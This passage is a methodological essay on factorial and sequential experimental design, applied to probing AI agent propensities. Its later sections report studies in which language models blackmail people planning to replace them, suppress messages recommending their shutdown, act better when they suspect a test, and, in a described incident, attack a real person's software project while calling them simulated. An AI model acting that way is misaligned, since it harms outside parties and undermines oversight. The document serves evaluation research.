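Li's rates can serve as rough prior probabilities for the invented agents. Both a lamp-seeker and the matching agent can produce a result in which only the lamp's column is large. For the lamp-seeker, the lamp has an active main effect (41%), the coin and the wall do not (59% each), and none of the three interactions between these features is active. For the matching agent, none of the three features has an active main effect, but the coin and the wall interact, which has a probability of 0.48% when neither has an active main effect. Multiplying the probabilities for each agent favours the lamp-seeker by about 130 to 1.

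The result with three equal effects is quite different. The probability that the coin, the wall and the lamp all have active main effects and don't interact is

0.41³ × 0.67³ = 0.021

The probability that only the coin and the wall have active main effects, and that these two features interact with each other but not with the lamp, is

0.41² × 0.59 × 0.33 × 0.955² = 0.030

The other two pairs, coin with lamp and wall with lamp, are just as likely. The three pairs together have a probability of about 0.09, so it is roughly four times as likely that one feature is idle as that all three attract the agent separately. This calculation leaves out more complicated agents, and the exact odds depend on rates that come from engineering. But an experimenter who sees three equal effects in aliased columns shouldn't assume they are three main effects, even though that model looks simplest.

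### Trials that leave interactions out

Experimenters often ignore interactions even when their design can estimate them. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examines 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017. In 19 of them, the researchers used a "short" model without interactions. Such a model has more statistical power if the interactions are zero, but otherwise it can lead to incorrect inferences. When Muralidharan and colleagues added the interactions, more than half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

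That doesn't prove the interactions were large. With two treatments coded 0 and 1, the full model estimates the effect of one treatment when the other is absent. This compares one quarter of the participants with another quarter, instead of half with half, so the variance of the estimate is twice as large. Some real effects would lose significance for this reason alone.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure an effect at one baseline or as an average. In a balanced full factorial coded +1 and −1, the main effects are averages, and adding interactions to the model doesn't change them. The eight-environment suite has too few responses to fit the full model.

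### Interactions between words

There is also some evidence from language models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked at the interactions that SPEX finds by hiding parts of an input, and noticed that a large interaction usually comes with large effects for smaller sets of the same features. They call this hierarchy, although it is closer to what statisticians call heredity.

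To measure it, they take the k largest effects for one input. For each effect, they remove one feature at a time and calculate what fraction of the resulting smaller sets also have effects among the k largest. For example, if the list includes the joint effect of features 1 and 3 and the effect of feature 1, but not the effect of feature 3, that interaction scores 50%. On 20 samples from a film review task and an image captioning task, the average score was above 80% for every k they tried.

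ProxySPEX uses this pattern to reduce the number of model calls. It masks random parts of the input, records the model's output each time and fits a set of small decision trees to the results. A tree builds up interactions by splitting on one feature and then on another. Because ProxySPEX gets the interactions from the fitted trees, it needs about a tenth as many calls as SPEX to account for the output equally well. Across four datasets, it predicted the output 15 to 25% better than a lasso that gave each feature a separate effect. The lasso stopped improving as Butler and colleagues added more masks, while ProxySPEX continued to improve, so the lasso was probably missing interactions.

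A model can score above 80% even if the individual words aren't important by themselves. By the conjunction rule, a model that responds only when five words are all present has equal effects for every subset of the five, and it would score 100%. A high score is therefore consistent with a model that depends heavily on whole phrases, but it is evidence against rules like the matching agent's, which has an interaction but no main effects. ProxySPEX is weak on such rules, and its trees did poorly when Butler and colleagues tested it on artificial functions made of five-feature interactions with no smaller effects.

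### How far this applies to agents

Hiding words is quite different from removing a coin or a threat. Words depend on their neighbours for their meaning, so we should expect many interactions between them. Hiding half of a text also produces a kind of input the model rarely gets, while a good environment suite contains only sensible scenarios. Butler and colleagues measured the model's score for a class, how improbable its original answer was under the model, or a similar quantity for images and captions, rather than the share of episodes in which an agent does something. An interaction on one scale may not appear on another. Their results are good evidence that an additive model of a language model's behaviour can be seriously incomplete, but they don't show how often two features of a scenario interact in controlling an agent's choice.

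Li's experiments are closer in form because they vary a few chosen factors and measure one response. But engineers often vary continuous quantities, such as the oil flow in the clutch, and Box and Hunter's defence of hierarchy is weaker for features that are either present or absent. Conjunctions may also be more common in agents, since training on features that always occur together doesn't discourage them.

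A preference for simple rules may make interactions less common. Some of Scimeca and colleagues' image classifiers followed colour almost completely, which amounts to one large main effect and almost no interactions. But those networks only classified drawn shapes, and an agent that acts over many steps may combine features more often.

Heredity is probably the safest of the three principles to apply to agents, because both kinds of evidence support it and conjunctions and either-or rules satisfy it exactly. It is most useful for deciding which interactions to investigate. If the coin, the wall and the lamp all have large estimates, the experimenter should suspect interactions among them before any others, and build environments in which two of the three appear without the third.

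## Adding environments to settle what is left ambiguous

The eight-environment maze suite cannot distinguish some explanations of the agent's behavior, because the lamp's main effect and the coin-and-wall interaction share a column. If the agent goes to the spot only in runs 4 and 8, it may want coins at the wall, or it may also need the lamp. If it goes in runs 1, 4, 5 and 8, it may want lamps, or it may go whenever the coin and the wall match. Adding an environment with a coin at the wall and no lamp shows whether the lamp matters in both cases, since the agent will go to the spot there unless it needs a lamp.

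### Where the explanations disagree

In general, the experimenter lists every explanation that fits the results so far, works out what each predicts in the 24 environments not yet built, and builds the one where the predictions disagree most. After each result, the experimenter crosses out the explanations whose predictions were wrong and repeats the process.

For an agent that went only in runs 4 and 8, at least five simple rules survive, including one that accepts any two of the coin, the wall and the lamp:

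| New environment | Coin at the wall | Coin beside a lamp | Lamp at the wall | All three | Any two of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin and wall, no lamp | goes | – | – | – | goes |
| coin and lamp, no wall | – | goes | – | – | goes |
| wall and lamp, no coin | – | – | goes | – | goes |
| none of the three | – | – | – | – | – |

Each of the first three environments separates two rules from the other three. If the five rules are equally likely, it takes 2.4 extra environments on average to find the right one. None of the rules involves yellow or the door, so the experimenter can set those features freely. If both stay as they were in training, the first new environment matches run 8 except that it has no lamp, so only the lamp can explain a change in behaviour.

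*GPdoemd* (2018), which describes software for choosing between scientific models, traces the rule of testing where predictions differ most to a 1965 paper by Hunter and Reiner. Box and Hill objected in 1967 that the rule ignores noise and uncertainty about the predictions. Noise matters when the behaviour is yes-or-no. If two explanations predict the behaviour in 45% and 60% of episodes in one environment, and in 1% and 13% in another, the gap is wider in the first environment, but an episode in the second provides about three and a half times as much evidence.

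### Reversing the signs

When many effects are unclear, adding a whole block of environments may be better. A *foldover* is a second suite made by reversing the signs of some or all factors in the first. Reversing all five factors in the maze turns run 1, which has a lamp and a door, into a yellow spot with a coin at the wall. It also turns run 8 into the bare spot that the original suite lacked.

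In the new environments D = −AB, so the coin-and-wall interaction enters the lamp's estimate with the opposite sign. Leaving aside interactions of three or more features,

first suite: estimate = τ(D) + τ(AB)

second suite: estimate = τ(D) − τ(AB)

The lamp's main effect is half the sum of the two estimates, and the interaction is half their difference. For the agent that wants coins at the wall, the estimates are 0.5 and −0.5, so the lamp's main effect is 0 and the interaction is 0.5.

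In the combined suite, a word stays in the defining relation if the foldover reverses an even number of its letters (Li and Lin, 2003, *Optimal Foldover Plans for Two-Level Fractional Factorial Designs*). Reversing every factor removes ABD and ACE, which have three letters each, and leaves I = BCDE, so no main effect shares a column with a two-feature interaction. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (Stallrich, Singh and colleagues, 2025) notes that reversing every factor guarantees this for any starting suite. A two-feature interaction has the same sign in an environment and in its mirror image, so it cancels when the experimenter compares the two.

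There are 32 ways to choose which signs to reverse, but they lead to only four suites, one of which is the original. Reversing the coin alone gives the same eight environments as reversing everything, and reversing the wall gives the same eight as reversing the lamp. This leaves few real options:

| Suite | Environments | Defining relation | Main effects free of two-feature interactions | Clear two-feature interactions, out of 10 |
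|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 8 | I = ABD = ACE = BCDE | none | 0 |
| original, plus all signs reversed | 16 | I = BCDE | all five | 4 |
| original, plus the lamp reversed | 16 | I = ACE | wall and lamp | 7 |
| half fraction from the start | 16 | I = ABCDE | all five | 10 |

Reversing the lamp is a good choice if the only doubts concern the lamp and the wall. Otherwise, reversing everything is safer.

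The half fraction is better than either, but the experimenter can't reach it by adding to the original suite, because any foldover keeps one of the original three words. A suite of eight environments that could be extended to the half fraction I = ABCDE would have to keep one feature constant or always change two features together. An experimenter who expects to need 16 environments should therefore start with the half fraction.

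With more factors, planning ahead can avoid this trade-off. Li and Lin describe a car company that studied six factors affecting crimp resistance. The engineers ran a 16-run resolution IV design and then needed another 16 runs, which could improve the design but not raise its resolution. If they had started with a particular resolution III design, folding it over would have given them resolution VI.

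The advice is different under conflict coding, where reversing every sign only swaps the two targets and so adds nothing. Reversing only the lamp works much better, because the 16 environments and their lamp-reversed versions together cover all 32 combinations, which makes every remaining effect estimable.

### Half a foldover

A *semifoldover* adds only half of the second suite. Stat-Ease's *Foldover*, a page of software documentation, describes it as reversing one factor while holding another constant. In the maze, the experimenter can hold yellow constant by taking runs 5 to 8, and switch the lamp in each:

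| Based on | New environment |
|---|---|
| run 5 | yellow |
| run 6 | coin, yellow, door, lamp |
| run 7 | wall, yellow, lamp |
| run 8 | coin, wall, yellow, door |

These four environments contain exactly the combinations of coin, wall and lamp that the original suite lacked. If yellow and the door don't affect the agent, the 12 environments amount to a full factorial in the other three features, so the experimenter can estimate every effect among them. This takes four fewer environments than a full foldover. But if yellow or the door does affect the agent, its effects can distort the results.

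### Weighing the explanations

Some surviving explanations are more plausible than others. In 1996 Meyer, Steinberg and Box proposed a Bayesian method that accounts for this when choosing follow-up runs. Each explanation starts with a prior weight, which is updated using the results of the first suite. The next environments are those that best separate the explanations with substantial weight.

Suppose the agent may want lamps, coins at the wall, or coins beside a lamp. As in earlier examples, it goes to the spot in 95% of episodes when its goal's condition holds and in 50% otherwise. The experimenter thinks a single-feature goal is more likely, so she gives lamps a prior weight of 0.6 and the other two goals 0.2 each.

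In the original suite, only runs 1 and 5, which have a lamp but no coin, distinguish the lamp-seeker from the other two. Suppose the agent goes to the spot in 7 of 10 episodes there. The probability of these results, in the order they occurred, is 0.95⁷ × 0.05³ = 0.000087 if the agent wants lamps. Under either alternative it is 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098, about 11 times as high. Multiplying each prior weight by the matching probability and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives 0.12 for the lamp-seeker and 0.44 for each of the other two.

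The criterion for the next environment is

MD = the sum over all ordered pairs of P(i) × P(j) × KL(i, j)

P(i) is the current weight of explanation i. KL(i, j), the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, is the average evidence per episode for i over j when i is true. The evidence from an episode is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that i and j gave its outcome. If one explanation gives an outcome a 95% probability and the other gives it 50%, the divergence is 0.49 when the first is true and 0.83 when the second is true. It is zero when the two explanations make the same predictions.

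| Next environment | Wants lamps | Coins at the wall | Coins beside a lamp | MD with prior weights | MD after the first suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin and wall, no lamp | 50% | 95% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| coin and lamp, no wall | 95% | 50% | 95% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| wall and lamp, no coin | 95% | 50% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| none of the three | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Before the first suite was run, the best environment was the one that singles out the lamp-seeker. The lamp-seeker is now unlikely, so an environment that separates the other two explanations is more useful. If the experimenter builds the environment in the top row and the agent goes to the spot in 9 of 10 episodes, the weight on coins at the wall rises to 0.96.

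*Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (2022) explains where such criteria come from. Ideally, one would maximise the expected fall in uncertainty about which model is right, but this is often hard to calculate, so Box and Hill derived an upper bound to use instead.

### A test with known answers

Meyer and colleagues tried their method on a reactor experiment in which all 32 responses were known. *Using the BsMD Package for Bayesian Screening and Model Discrimination* (Barrios Zamudio, 2023) reproduces the analysis, which starts from the same eight combinations of signs as the maze suite and gives each factor a prior probability of 0.25 of being active.

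The eight responses give estimated effects of 20.3 for B, 13.3 for D and 12.3 for A. The estimate for A is misleading because A shares its column with the BD interaction. In the full data, the effect of A is only −1.4 and that of the BD interaction is 13.3. The Bayesian analysis suitably reflected the uncertainty at this stage, giving no factor more than a 0.38 probability of being active.

The criterion then selected four more runs. In the maze, these are coin and wall; coin and lamp; wall and lamp; and coin, lamp and door. All four break the rule D = AB, and the first three are the disagreements in the earlier table of five rules. With the new responses, the probabilities rose to 0.94 for B, 0.87 for D and 0.65 for E, and fell to 0.01 for A. B, D and E are the three factors with large effects in the full data.

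But the final weights depend heavily on the priors. Consonni and Deldossi (2014), in *Objective Bayesian Model Discrimination in Follow-up Experimental Designs*, repeated the exercise with priors that need less tuning. After 12 runs, the combination of B, D and E got a weight of 0.86 when their models had interactions of at most two factors, but only 0.21 when they allowed three-factor interactions. In the second case, the leading explanation was that no factor mattered. An experimenter should try several reasonable priors before trusting a high weight.

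### Separating aliases without new environments

Wu (2017), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, argues that it is sometimes possible to separate aliased effects by analysing the existing data differently. The method replaces interactions with *conditional main effects*. The coin's conditional main effect at the wall is

(A|B+) = average response with a coin at the wall − average response without a coin at the wall

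As in the earlier comparison of baselines, (A|B+) is the main effect plus the interaction, and (A|B−), the effect away from the wall, is the main effect minus the interaction. When a main effect and an interaction have similar sizes, the analyst replaces both with one conditional effect. In a filtration experiment, this reduced five significant effects to three, and the model fitted about as well. One of the three was that stirring rate mattered only at a low formaldehyde concentration, which engineers can interpret more easily than an interaction.

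When two interactions share a column, clear main effects can help to tell them apart. Suppose the wall-and-yellow interaction is aliased with the lamp-and-door interaction, as in the 16 environments with I = BCDE. If the shared column and the wall's main effect are both large, while the lamp and the door have no main effects, a single effect of the wall, conditional on yellow, explains both large estimates. Accepting that explanation means assuming effect heredity, which is the principle that interactions come with main effects. An agent that went to the spot whenever the lamp and the door matched would violate this assumption.

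The method cannot resolve the tie in the original maze suite. At the wall, D = AB means that the lamp is present exactly when the coin is, so the two have identical conditional effects there. Peng (2018), in *Discussion*, found this problem in an eight-run experiment on how quickly people's eyes focus, which also had D = AB. The estimates for A, B and D were all large. A model with B and (A|B+) and another with B and (D|B+) both explained 99.05% of the variation, and Peng asks which to choose. The eight runs can't distinguish the models, because both make the same prediction in every run. A conditional effect is therefore best treated as another explanation to test in a new environment.

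### Changes between batches

Building environments in stages can introduce differences between batches that a fixed suite avoids. A company may update its model in between, or the experimenter may write the later scenarios in a slightly different style. The two halves of a foldover act as blocks, so a change that raises every response in the second batch equally doesn't affect the estimated main effects. Li and Lin report that the best foldovers remain the best when the analysis allows for a difference between the batches.

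A single extra environment has no such protection. If the agent goes to a coin at the wall less often once the lamp is gone, the cause could be the missing lamp or the update. The experimenter should therefore rerun a few old environments alongside the new one, including one where the response was high and one where it was low.

Another problem is that the first results determine what the experimenter tests next. If the lamp gets a follow-up because its estimated effect was the largest of seven, that estimate is probably too high, since the largest estimate is usually large partly by chance. The new environments provide a fairer estimate of the lamp's effect. Explanations that the experimenter thought of only after seeing the results also deserve low prior weights, because an imaginative person can find a rule to fit any eight responses.

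### When to stop

An experimenter who checks for significance after every batch is more likely to get a false alarm. With five checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is about 14%. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* avoids this with *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The experimenter multiplies the e-values from successive batches and can reject the hypothesis as soon as the product reaches 20. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the experimenter checks.

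Suppose the hypothesis is that the agent goes to the spot in 50% of episodes in the environment with a coin at the wall and no lamp, and the alternative is that it does so in 95%. Each visit multiplies the evidence against the hypothesis by 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, and each failure to visit multiplies it by 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. If the hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is (1.9 + 0.1)/2 = 1, as required. Five visits in a row bring the evidence to 24.8, which is above the threshold of 20, so the experimenter can stop there. After one failure, it takes nine visits to pass 20.

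With Bayesian weights, the usual rule is to stop when one explanation has nearly all the weight or the budget runs out. *GPdoemd* points out that this only ranks the explanations against each other, so a poor explanation can get nearly all the weight if the others are worse. If the agent goes to the spot in 2 of 20 episodes, explanations that predict 50% will gain weight over those that predict 95%, although none fits. It is better to discard explanations that fit badly and stop when one remains, none remain or the budget runs out. If none remain, the agent is probably responding to something that isn't on the list.

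### The same budget, fixed or sequential

The reactor data allow a rough comparison of three ways to spend 12 runs. Barrios Zamudio reports the probability that each factor is active:

| Choice of runs | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 runs, then 4 chosen together | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 8 runs, then 4 chosen one at a time | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| 12-run Plackett-Burman design, fixed in advance | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

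The fixed design did about as well as the sequential ones, and choosing runs one at a time brought no clear benefit. The three analyses used slightly different priors and only one data set, so small differences in the table mean little.

Adapting can even be harmful. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* simulates a test that runs for up to eight batches of 32 observations and stops once it has established that two effects are too small to matter. Repeating the same balanced design took 1.4 batches on average, while a design that shifted later batches towards the direction suggested by earlier estimates took 5.4. In an experiment with prompts for a language model, the balanced design stopped after four of eight batches, while the adaptive one used all eight without reaching a conclusion. These tests check for an effect in any direction, so a design that concentrates on one direction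 is at a disadvantage. The balanced design also kept the effects of interest separate from the nuisance effects from the start, whereas repeating the eight-environment maze suite would leave the same effects aliased.

For the maze, the choice depends mostly on how much work each environment takes and how long the delay is between batches. Using eight environments and two or three follow-ups instead of the 16 in the half fraction saves five or six days of writing if each scenario takes a day. But the follow-ups only separate explanations that the experimenter has listed, whereas the half fraction separates all ten two-feature interactions, whether or not anyone suspected them. If a program can generate the mazes in seconds, there is little reason not to build all 32.

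## What factorial studies of language model agents have found

A program can generate text scenarios as easily as mazes if someone first writes passages for it to swap in and out. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Propensity Inference*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. They varied 12 factors in 11 scenarios and collected 628,653 episodes from 23 language models. They measured *unsanctioned behaviour*, in which a model acts on its own initiative in a way that violates norms or people's intentions.

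### Twelve factors in eleven scenarios

In one scenario, the model sorts a chief executive's messages and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing it. In another, it filters spam and can discard a genuine security alert. A second language model judged each episode against a written description of the behaviour. The 11 scenarios come from only six stories, since some are variations on the same one. (Järviniemi and colleagues call each scenario an environment, but in the terms of factorial design, every combination of levels within a scenario is a separate environment.)

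The studies varied factors instead of just counting misbehaviour because several explanations can fit the same rate. A model that resists shutdown may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may be manipulative enough to produce whatever behaviour its designers want. Adding and removing a threat to the model helps distinguish these explanations.

Six of the factors are *strategic*, meaning that they should matter to a model that chooses effective means to a goal. The other six are there for comparison:

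| Factor | Type | Levels | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model has a stated goal | strategic | 2 | among the four largest |
| its goal conflicts with people's goals | strategic | 2 | among the four largest |
| a threat to replace or restrict it | strategic | 3 | raises it, but less consistently |
| human review of its actions | strategic | 2 | weak and inconsistent |
| whether the action would work | strategic | 2 | small |
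| privacy of its reasoning | strategic | 8 | less consistent |
| instruction to avoid misbehaving | non-strategic | 5 | among the four largest |
| instruction to act alone or consult people | non-strategic | 5 | among the four largest |
| instruction on how to reason | non-strategic | 6 | smaller than the top four |
| amount of irrelevant material | non-strategic | 2 | differs between developers |
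| date of the scenario | non-strategic | 8 | no consistent direction |
| name of the tag around its reasoning | non-strategic | 8 | very small |

A full factorial would need about 7.4 million environments for each scenario, but Järviniemi and colleagues ran an average of about 2,500 episodes per model and scenario. For every episode, they drew the level of each factor at random, independently of the other factors, instead of using a planned fraction of the full factorial. A model therefore hardly ever got the same environment twice.

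Because misbehaviour was rare, the researchers gave a higher probability to the levels they expected to produce it. For instance, the model's goal conflicted with people's goals in 75% of episodes, and the unsanctioned action would have worked in 85%. Uneven splits make comparisons less precise. With an 85–15 split, the variance of a comparison is about twice that with equal halves. The splits also weight the averages, so the effect of a threat, for example, mostly reflects episodes with a goal conflict.

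### The regression and the strategic share

Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

F₁ is the level of the first factor, and c₁ assigns a number to each of its levels. The pooled analysis used the same c's for all models and scenarios but gave each pair of model and scenario its own b, so that a model that misbehaves often doesn't distort the effects. Each number in the c's had a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Like penalised regression, this keeps the estimates finite but pulls poorly measured effects towards zero.

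To compare the two types of factor, they fitted the regression four times for each model, with the strategic factors, the non-strategic ones, all 12 and none. The measure of fit was the log-likelihood, which is higher when the regression gave higher probabilities to what happened. Let A′, B′ and C′ be the improvements over the regression with no factors from adding the strategic factors, the non-strategic factors and all 12. Then

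strategic share = (A′ − B′ + C′) / 2C′

Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60, the non-strategic ones alone by 50, and all of them together by 100. The strategic factors contribute 60 if they are added first and 100 − 50 = 50 if they are added second. The average is 55, or 55% of the total improvement, which is the same share the formula gives.

The strategic share was slightly above half overall, and between 30% and 70% for most models. Six of the 23 models provided too little evidence to include. More capable models did not have consistently higher or lower shares. The numbers are hard to interpret, as Järviniemi and colleagues note, because the share depends on how forceful each passage is. A longer and more alarming threat could raise the share without any change in the model.

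### Which factors mattered

The results were clearest for goals, where detectable effects of a stated goal or a goal conflict on a model in a scenario were in the expected direction 92% of the time. Instructions also mostly worked as expected. Models misbehaved less when told not to and more when told to act independently. Adding irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and made almost no difference to Google's.

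In the earlier ablation, removing a single instruction made Claude Opus 4.1 blackmail people much less often. *Propensity Inference* includes nearly the same instruction as one level of its factor for how to reason, but that factor's effect was not among the four largest. The comparison is loose because the models and behaviours differ. Still, an instruction can easily be decisive in one scenario and matter much less on average.

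Whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference to the models' behavior, which is some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive them. But Järviniemi and colleagues say they don't know whether the models noticed the signs that an action would fail. Such a sign might be a single calendar entry, while a goal conflict often took up several paragraphs. The uneven split also made this effect harder to measure.

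### One scenario behind the largest trend

The most consistent trend was that more capable models reacted more strongly to goal conflict. The effect was especially large in Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Much of the effect in these three models came from one scenario, in which a director asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the unsanctioned behaviour is failing to send it. The three models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often held it back and asked the director for clarification when there was one.

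A well-meaning model could show the same effect as one protecting its assigned goal, because checking with the user is more sensible when the request is in stronger tension with the company's plans. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it counts both asking a question and sabotage as failure to send the email. Recording questions as a third outcome, as with maze agents that reach neither target, would have helped.

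Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without four scenarios in which the unsanctioned behaviour was arguably acceptable, including this one. For the more capable half of the models, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts became much smaller, and strategic factors explained less of the behaviour. Most other effects hardly changed. The average over 11 scenarios had therefore hidden how strongly the effect of goal conflict depended on the scenario.

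For some models, the averages are based on few scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in only two of the 11, and GPT-5 in one.

### The interactions left out

The regression adds up the effects of the 12 factors and includes no interactions between them. In an appendix, Järviniemi and colleagues describe an exploratory test of whether an action's chance of success matters more when the model has a goal, when nobody reviews its actions or when it gets particular instructions on how to reason. They found no significant interactions and did not investigate further. They expected interactions to be hard to estimate, to average out across models and scenarios, and to be smaller than main effects.

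The first reason is certainly right for these data. An action that would fail and a model without a stated goal occur together in only 1.65% of episodes, so the variance of their estimated interaction is about five times what it would be with equal splits, and a null result is only weak evidence against an interaction. There are also 66 pairs of factors, and because many factors have several levels, their interactions would need 734 coefficients, compared with 41 for the main effects.

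The second reason is weaker if the aim is to identify one model's goal, because an interaction that differs between models averages out when the models are pooled but may still control one model's behavior. The third reason is the effect hierarchy principle, which has exceptions.

For a few pairs of model and scenario, the researchers also ran a sample of environments 30 times each to measure how predictable the behaviour is once every factor's level is fixed. Even with extra factors specific to the scenario, the regression captured on average only about half of what was predictable. With the 12 main factors alone, it often captured much less. Interactions between factors could account for some of the rest, as could unlisted details such as which documents a model received.

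### Random combinations or a planned fraction

Random sampling suited this experiment because each new combination required only another episode. With so many episodes, random sampling also avoids exact aliasing. In the eight-environment maze suite, the lamp and the coin-and-wall interaction have identical columns. If the experimenter instead ran 2,500 episodes and drew the five features at random for each, the correlation between those two columns would typically be about 1/√2,500 = 0.02. An interaction of 0.5 would shift the lamp's estimate by only about 0.01. The experimenter could also look for any two-feature interaction without having planned for it.

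Random assignment loses its advantage when there are few environments. With eight, the typical correlation between two features is 1/√8 = 0.35, and there is about an 11% chance that one of the five features never varies or that two of them always change together, which would make the suite useless for those features. A planned fraction rules this out, so it is the better choice when every environment takes a day to write or every run is a long task.

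Switching factors is easy, but someone still has to write the scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues found it difficult to invent scenarios that could sensibly include all 12 factors, and they consider this the main bottleneck on the number of really different scenarios. They did not fully succeed, since goal conflict and the threat to the model each vary in only four of the six scenarios.

As with maze layouts, running more episodes can't make up for having too few scenarios. If a factor's effect in a scenario typically differs by 10 points from its average across scenarios, an estimate from four scenarios has a standard error of at least 5 points. The pooled regression assumes the same effects in every scenario, so its intervals are probably too narrow for predicting what would happen in a new one. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a better model would treat each scenario as a draw from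 a wider population, but it would need many more scenarios.

An experimenter can also combine the two methods, using a planned fraction for the features that need a new story and drawing the passages that are easy to change at random within each story. The plan protects the comparisons that depend on only a few stories, and the random draws cover many more combinations of passages than anyone could plan.

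### Tuning a scenario until the agent misbehaves

Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no unsanctioned behaviour in their first scenarios, so they had to revise the scenarios to produce some. Revising scenarios this way risks *circular analysis*, in which an experimenter tunes a scenario until the model misbehaves, removes one feature, and attributes the resulting drop in misbehaviour to that feature.

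Suppose a threat has no effect on average, but small differences in wording shift the rate of misbehaviour with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a wording's effect with the threat doesn't predict its effect without it. An experimenter writes ten versions that include the threat and keeps the one with the highest rate, which is typically about 1.5 standard deviations, or 15 points, above average. When the experimenter removes the threat from that version, the rate falls by about 15 points, back to the average, so the threat appears to have caused the misbehaviour.

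*Propensity Inference* addressed this by testing every revision on randomly drawn combinations of levels and randomly chosen models. The researchers looked for revisions that raised the average rate across combinations, so a revision had to work without the threat as well as with it. This protection is incomplete because 75% of the draws included some form of threat, which favoured revisions that worked with one. The researchers acknowledge this problem but don't think it is serious. They also accept that the finished scenarios are still unusually good at producing misbehaviour, so the effects may differ in ordinary use.

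Circular analysis is a concern for the best-known earlier experiments of this kind. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed models in invented companies, where some models blackmailed people who planned to replace them. They varied a goal conflict and a threat to the model, and tested each without the other, which can show whether either alone is enough to produce misbehaviour in a given scenario. But they also list the changes they made to bring the behaviour out. Their ablations therefore can't fully establish whether models misbehaved because of a general tendency towards self-preservation or because the scenario was tuned to produce misbehaviour when a threat was present.

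In the later study, both goal conflicts and threats again increased unsanctioned behaviour, which supports the earlier study's main finding. Threats had a less consistent effect there across models and scenarios than goal conflicts did. The two studies are not entirely independent, because some of the later study's scenarios were adapted from the earlier study.

### When the agent suspects a test

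A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. If the factors in the experiment affect this suspicion, it becomes an unlisted variable that changes along with them.

Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs of suspicion. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed suspicion in 30% of the episodes they checked, with rates of 69% in one corporate email scenario and 6% in the scenario about computer chips. They then applied the same regression to suspicion in the three Claude 4.5 models. Goal conflicts and threats increased the odds of suspicion, but at most doubled them. Human review and the action's chance of working affected suspicion by a similar amount, although both had little influence on misbehaviour.

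This can distort a result. Suppose, for example, that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves in 10% of episodes without a goal conflict and 40% with one. If the conflict also raises the share of episodes in which the model suspects a test from 20% to 33%, the experimenter sees misbehaviour in 8% of episodes without the conflict and 27% with it. The measured effect is 19 percentage points, but it would be 30 if the model never suspected a test.

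Discarding the episodes in which a model writes that it suspects a test may leave episodes that are not comparable, because the conflict affects which ones remain and a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Järviniemi and colleagues considered using a regression to estimate how suspicion affects behaviour, but their data provided no strong evidence either way. It would be better to make the signs of a test a factor, for example by having a realistic and an obviously artificial version of each scenario.

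### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested several models on a cybersecurity challenge that required retrieving hidden data from a practice network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into the software project of someone unconnected with the test, while claiming in its reasoning that this person was simulated. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

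Mythos 5 may have mistaken the person for part of the exercise, or it may have had enough evidence to know better but not acted on it. To distinguish these explanations, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access.

In long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier progress. The researchers added clarifications to the summary from just before the attack. These included facts about the person's long-standing account, a warning that real people would suffer the consequences and a statement that the person was not an authorised target. They ran 25 episodes with each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, choosing which ones to include at random. In separate tests, they asked the model directly about the person and the limits of the task.

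When given about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that continuing would be harmful and outside the task. But its attack rate stayed the same, and it attacked in every episode even with all 16. Lack of information is therefore a poor explanation for the behaviour, at least in the replays.

A direct order made far more difference. Attacks fell from 25 of 25 episodes to 3 of 25 when the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack. The section also repeated that the people were real and out of bounds, and told the model to undo what it had done. The drop could come from the order, the repetition or the prominence of a separate section. The researchers tested this section only on top of the other 16 changes, so the experiment doesn't show whether an order would work as well without the facts.

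The researchers also replaced misleading terms from the model's original summary, which had called the people "personas", in every replay, including those with no clarifications. Mythos 5 kept attacking anyway, so it did not need those terms in the summary to continue, but the replays can't show whether the terms contributed to the original attack.

The random sets could in principle show which clarifications changed the model's answers. On average, each clarification is present in half of the 225 episodes. But clarifications tend to appear together, because an episode with 14 has nearly all of them and one with 2 has hardly any. If the sets were otherwise random, the correlation between any two clarifications would be about 0.38, which would make the variance of each effect estimate about 1.5 times what it would be in a balanced design. Drawing each clarification independently would avoid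 this correlation, but then almost every episode would have between 4 and 12 clarifications.

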